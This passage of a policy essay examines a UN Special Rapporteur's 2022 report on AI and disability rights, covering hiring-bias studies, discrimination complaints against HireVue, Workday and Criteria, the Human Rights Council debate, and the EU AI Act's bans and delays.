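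Quinn would reply that inclusive equality already covers much of this, since it includes redistribution and participation. His definition supports that reply, but his diagnosis of the harm is narrower. He traced it to poor data, lack of transparency, missing accommodation and weak remedies, and the insurer could fix all four and still rank people by a score. His own example of care robots shows the difficulty, since a provider that replaced human carers with machines for all its clients would treat them alike but might isolate them all. He came closest to asking whether a system should exist at all when he proposed that states consider a moratorium on the riskiest systems.

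Quinn may also have separated equality from privacy too sharply. Binns and Kirkham argued that disabled people's organizations can challenge harmful AI in new ways by combining equality law with data protection law. But the Austrian case showed that data protection law cannot replace equality law.

### Evidence since 2025

Quinn overstated some of his evidence. He wrote "Evidence shows" before a list of conditions, including Down's syndrome and cleft lip, for which facial analysis may not work well. His source, Guo and colleagues, introduced the same list with "We hypothesize" and called for tests. They did have evidence for some other failures, such as speech recognition that works poorly for deaf accents.

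*ABLEIST* (2025), a Cornell University study, provides more direct evidence on language models. It tested six of them on 2,820 hiring scenarios in which the candidates differed in disability, gender, nationality and caste. Five of its eight measures of harm covered prejudice about disability, including presenting disabled people as inspiring or superhuman, and the other three covered harms that combine disability with another identity. Disabled candidates fared significantly worse. Tokenism, for instance, rose sharply for disabled candidates who also belonged to a marginalized gender or caste. Many existing tools for detecting harmful output missed these problems.

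This study and the one on disclosure used simulated hiring, so they can't show how many people have lost jobs. They support Quinn's view that the central problem is unequal treatment, since the models treated candidates differently because of disability. But they also complicate his explanation. The hiring tools he described took their standards from an employer's past hires, whereas a language model learns from enormous amounts of general text, so it could give biased results even to an employer with an excellent hiring record.

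The closest real case to Quinn's argument is that of D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the tax software company Intuit. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other lawyers filed her complaint in March 2025 with Colorado's civil rights agency and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had helped lead a team of about 400 for three tax seasons and had earned a bonus every year. When she applied for promotion in 2024, Intuit sent her to a video interview on HireVue's platform. The invitation warned that questions were timed and gave an address for technical support, but none for accommodations.

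D.K. knew from experience whom to ask, and requested captions typed by a person. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software. She found no such option and relied on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and she later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening". Her lawyers allege disability and race discrimination. They argue that HireVue's speech recognition was likely to misread her deaf accent and lower her score.

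Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this interview. If he is right, the claim about AI scoring fails, but the claim about captions is unaffected. The dispute also illustrates Quinn's point about secrecy. D.K. inferred from an e-mail's return address and generic wording that software had judged her, and when she asked for her personnel file she received very little.

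Missing subtitles are an accessibility problem, however, and Quinn had put accessibility second to equal treatment. In D.K.'s case the two are hard to separate, because the inaccessible interview created the need for an accommodation and may have affected the result.

There is no public ruling or settlement. Public Justice, one of the organizations representing her, records only the filing on its page *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, and in 2026 Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* gave no outcome either.

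A larger American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, suggests that remedies are hard but not impossible to obtain. It is mainly about age discrimination by software that screens job applicants. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to compel production of two key categories of evidence the plaintiffs wanted, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood reported in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the court let one plaintiff's disability claim go ahead the following month. She had added allegations of proxy discrimination, in which software relies on another trait that stands in for disability.

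A complaint that the ACLU (2026) filed in California in October may avoid part of the evidence problem. It concerns Emotify, a hiring test from Criteria Corporation that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism, and that employers may not give applicants a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. This argument relies on the test's questions, which every applicant can see, so the lawyers can make it without knowing how the software scores the answers.

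## The Human Rights Council debate and the disputes that followed

Quinn presented the report on the morning of 14 March 2022, and most of the governments that spoke welcomed it. The fullest account is UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Discusses Artificial Intelligence in the Context of the Rights*, a press summary and not an official record.

Quinn told the delegates that many developers already worked with disabled people, but that algorithms could embed "ableist assumptions", meaning prejudices about what disabled people are worth or can do. For example, he said, software might treat an applicant's facial disfigurement as a sign of untrustworthiness and rule them out for a job before anyone considered their merits or a reasonable accommodation. He said the prospect of challenging such a rejection was "practically zero".

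Quinn wrote that there was "documentary evidence" of algorithms judging disabled people untrustworthy from their faces. This is plausible but poorly documented. The only study he cited in that paragraph, by Guo and colleagues, offered hypotheses.

He ended his presentation by asking for "a collaborative space" in which companies, governments and civil society would work on the benefits and harms together. He called this the most important of his requests. After the debate he made three proposals:

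- Designers and civil society should cooperate from the start of a product's design, and both would need new skills to do it.
- Designers should use AI to find reasonable accommodations, instead of letting it bypass them.
- States should balance the intellectual property rights that keep algorithms hidden against the Convention.

The third proposal conflicts with the collaborative space, because companies would join that space voluntarily and could keep their algorithms confidential. UN Geneva did not record him mentioning his proposed moratorium in either speech.

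### What governments said

More than 70 governments and organizations appear to have spoken. UN Geneva printed two lists of speakers under the right to food, the Council's next subject. The first includes the International Disability Alliance and every government quoted here, so it is almost certainly the list for Quinn's session. Eight of the statements, made on behalf of 17 states, are available in full. Most come from Europe, and India's is the only one from a developing country.

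New Zealand gave the clearest support. In *49th session, Human Rights Council* (2022), from its foreign ministry, MFAT, it endorsed the report's recommendations and singled out the idea of using AI to identify when someone needs an accommodation. The Nordic-Baltic countries called the study "groundbreaking" in *HRC49* (2022). In *Statement by Austria, Croatia, Slovenia* (2022), the three governments used the sharpest language about harm. They said that AI "often fuels discrimination" and that secrecy was one of the biggest obstacles to countering it. They did not mention Austria's own job-service algorithm, which was then before the courts.

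In *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022), Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) praised the country's "world-leading" disability insurance scheme and the AI tools that members already used for reading and communication. It recommended strong anti-discrimination and privacy laws and proper consultation, but did not mention that the government had abandoned its plan for algorithmic budgets in the same scheme eight months earlier.

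The UK government thought its existing law was sufficient. According to its *UN Human Rights Council 49* (2022), the Equality Act 2010 prohibits disability discrimination by employers and service providers, including when they use algorithms. The Act does prohibit this, but as Quinn had argued, rejected applicants can't use such a law unless they suspect discrimination.

Six of the eight statements ended with a question asking for advice. The most practical came from Luxembourg (2022), which asked how states should help disabled people's organizations gain the capacity to monitor AI. Ireland's *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur* (2022) asked about the role of national human rights institutions. None of the eight mentioned the moratorium, and no government said it would stop any sales. New Zealand endorsed all the recommendations, which in principle included the moratorium.

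Civil society groups were more specific. The European Disability Forum publicized the report before the session and repeated Quinn's phrase about getting the best from AI and avoiding the worst. ILGA's *Statement by International Lesbian and Gay Association* (2022) welcomed his emphasis on inclusive equality but objected that he had not mentioned LGBTI people. The objection is fair, because when Quinn listed disabled people who also have another identity, he included indigenous people, migrants, minorities, women, children and older people but not LGBTI people. ILGA feared that software would infer sexual orientation or gender identity from personal data, and that families and care providers would use it to watch disabled people who depend on them.

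### The objection from poverty

One speaker, whom UN Geneva did not name, rejected the choice of subject. The speaker said that millions of people had no access to water and food, let alone digital technology. AI was "still very fancy" for many developing countries, the speaker added, and it would be better to prioritize the sectors that affect disabled people's daily lives.

Quinn replied that AI offered "unparalleled opportunities to leapfrog obstacles in development". Countries leapfrog when they skip a stage of development, as many did by adopting mobile phones without first building a full landline network. He thought AI could narrow the gap between urban and rural areas, help in humanitarian crises and adapt public services to each person. UN Geneva recorded no example of a country where AI had done this for disabled people.

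One of the two claims in the speaker's objection, that AI is remote from the lives of the very poor, is only partly true. A woman who has never owned a phone may still need a fingerprint or face scan to prove who she is. If the scanner can't read her finger or face and the office has no other procedure, she may lose access to health care or be unable to vote. Quinn had raised this problem in the report, along with the use of software to decide who is eligible for benefits.

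The other claim is about priorities, and Quinn's reply does not refute it. A government with little money may do more for disabled people with water points and wheelchairs than with AI. It could test this by introducing an AI service in some districts and spending the same amount on conventional help in similar ones, then comparing after a few years how many disabled people were in school, in work or receiving the support they were due. The trial would have to count people without phones, because a survey of the service's users would miss the people the speaker had in mind. To test the risks, it could compare how often automated systems and human officials turn away eligible disabled applicants.

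Nobody seems to have run such a comparison. In *Leaving no one behind* (2025), a background note for a conference, the UN Secretariat complained of a lack of statistics and evidence-based studies on AI and disabled people. The available data concern access, and they support the speaker's position. The Secretariat reported that most disabled people still lack some essential assistive technologies. Across 46 countries or areas, the share of disabled people using the internet averaged 11 percentage points lower than that of non-disabled people.

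However, money for technology does not always have to come from the budget for food and water. OHCHR's *Rights of persons with disabilities and digital technologies and devices* (2025) cites Grenada, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, and Trinidad and Tobago, which use universal service funds to supply disabled people with devices and connections. Governments can require telecommunications companies to pay into such funds.

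Many developing countries want the technology. India told the Council that technology could break physical, educational and financial barriers for its 26.8 million disabled people (Permanent Mission of India, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 3*, 2022). In July 2026 China spoke for 65 countries at the Council in favour of using AI to improve accessibility, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN*, 2026). These statements express governments' hopes and don't show whether poor disabled people have gained anything.

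On present evidence, the speaker has the better case about AI's benefits and Quinn about its risks. His advice on public purchasing is also relatively easy to follow. A ministry buying a foreign identity system can write into the contract that the supplier must provide an alternative for people the scanner can't read, which is easier to arrange before the system arrives than afterwards.

### Moratorium, ban or regulation

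Quinn worded his most restrictive recommendation cautiously. He asked states to "consider imposing a moratorium" on the sale and use of the AI systems with the greatest risk of discrimination until adequate safeguards were in place. The moratorium "may include" facial and emotion recognition. He also asked states to consider postponing deployment until disabled people's organizations had taken part in a full audit. Bachelet had gone further in September 2021, telling states to impose moratoriums on high-risk systems and ban those that could not comply with human rights law. Quinn also left out the "red lines" he had promised in his call for input.

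The main options differ in what happens while safeguards are missing.

| Approach | While safeguards are missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | The use is illegal, and safeguards would not make it legal | EU rule on inferring emotions at work |
| Moratorium | Nobody may sell or use the system yet | Quinn's recommendation |
| Case-by-case regulation | The system is legal only if it meets set requirements, once these apply | EU rules for high-risk systems |
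| General equality law | The system is legal, and victims can sue | Britain's position in 2022 |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best available evidence of what governments would accept. Since February 2025 it has banned the use of AI at work and in education to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment, so an employer in the EU may not use software to score applicants' enthusiasm from their facial expressions, a practice Quinn had criticized.

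Quinn's example in Geneva probably falls outside the ban, because trustworthiness is a character trait, not an emotion. The Act separately prohibits sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include disability, so the Act addresses part of ILGA's concern more directly than Quinn's. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, but leaves many other uses of the technology legal.

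Most software that screens job applicants is legal too, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Its providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accessibility. The accessibility requirement gave the European Disability Forum part of what it had asked for. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for hiring software and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

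During such a delay, companies can go on selling the software without the Act's new safeguards, although general equality and data protection law still applies. A moratorium would have kept the software off the market. In 2025, the EU told the other parties to the Convention that the Act "ensures" protection from risks such as discrimination and bias (*EU Statement*, from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS), but the Act's rules for hiring software did not yet apply.

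One weakness of Quinn's proposal was that it covered whole technologies. The UN Secretariat's note describes a system that uses facial recognition to tell blind people who is near them and where those people are looking. A moratorium on selling facial recognition would stop blind people from buying this system unless the state made an exception. A full audit may also be impossible because disabilities vary so much. If so, a strict government would never lift the moratorium, and a lax one would accept a token audit.

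The better rule would restrict particular uses, as the EU does, and keep risky ones off the market until the safeguards applied, as Quinn would. A blind person could use facial recognition to recognize a friend, but an employer could not use it to rank faces. For software meant to detect something that faces don't reliably show, such as honesty, a ban makes more sense than a moratorium because no audit could fix the problem.

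The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain the emotion recognition ban, and negotiators added it after Quinn's report appeared. This timing does not prove that he influenced them, because the EU's data protection authorities had called for a general ban on emotion recognition in June 2021, six months before he finished writing.

### The request for a general comment

Quinn also asked the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities to consider a general comment on what the Convention requires regarding AI, both of states and of the companies they regulate. General comments are not binding, but they carry more weight than a Special Rapporteur's reading of the treaty. A general comment on AI could have settled whether employers must plan accommodations before anyone applies, and whether article 30 extends to trade secrets.

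The Committee has not produced a general comment on AI. In August 2026 it adopted two general comments on emergencies and one on political participation, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Commemorates the Twentieth Anniversary* (2026). It had already chosen international cooperation as the topic of its next one, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Concludes Thirty-Fourth Session* (2026). That comment could address AI, since the Convention's article on cooperation includes sharing assistive technology, but discrimination by an employer's software would not fit the topic well.

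Lack of money is part of the explanation. A UN official told the Committee's members in the United Nations' *843rd Meeting, 35th Session, Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2026) that the UN's cash crisis had cut their meeting time in 2026 to five weeks. But the Committee was already preparing its work on emergencies in March 2023, a year after Quinn's presentation. It could choose among subjects then, and it reasonably put war and disasters first.

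The Committee can still raise AI when it reviews individual states and the EU. In June 2026, the European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing to the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with* (2026) gave the Committee material on the EU's AI Act.

### How later UN documents used the report

Other UN bodies have cited Quinn but returned to the emphasis on access that he had tried to move away from. OHCHR summarized his report in one paragraph of its January 2025 study, A/HRC/58/33, mentioning both the potential and the risks of AI. It organized the study around six concerns: access, affordability, training, awareness, integration into public services and international cooperation. Discrimination is not one of the six, but OHCHR called for transparency and anti-discrimination measures when discussing online government services. It separately cited a Kenyan law that lets people challenge decisions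 made solely by automated processing.

In June 2025 the states that have ratified the Convention held a round table in New York on AI "as a tool for supporting inclusivity". In the background note, the Secretariat named Quinn first among the "critics" of AI, although he had told the Council that the technology offered unparalleled opportunities. The Secretariat also put bias first in its list of problems and cited him for it.

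The Secretariat's note draws on Quinn's work more than its citations suggest. Quinn had written that disabled people must have support to access their data, share it securely, understand how it is used, control it and delete it. The note's sentence on privacy lists the same items in the same order and in nearly the same words, but it omits deletion and does not cite him. Its warning about automated cost-cutting in health care also closely follows his. Whoever drafted the note had evidently worked from his text, or from another that copied it. The similar wording is better evidence of influence than a footnote, but only of influence on a discussion paper. Showing influence on policy would require a law, purchasing rule or court decision based on his argument.

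The Human Rights Council's March 2026 resolution calls on states to ensure access to affordable and accessible digital technologies. That would help many disabled people, but not an applicant whom an employer's software has wrongly rejected.

OHCHR came closer to Quinn's concerns in a general report on AI in June 2026. According to *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of that report, the office told states not to deploy AI, or to prohibit it, in high-risk areas where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. Its examples include welfare administration and border control. It also wanted independent assessments of the systems that governments buy, and an end to excessive trade-secret claims that keep people from getting justice. Quinn had made similar demands, but so had Bachelet in her 2021 report from the same office.
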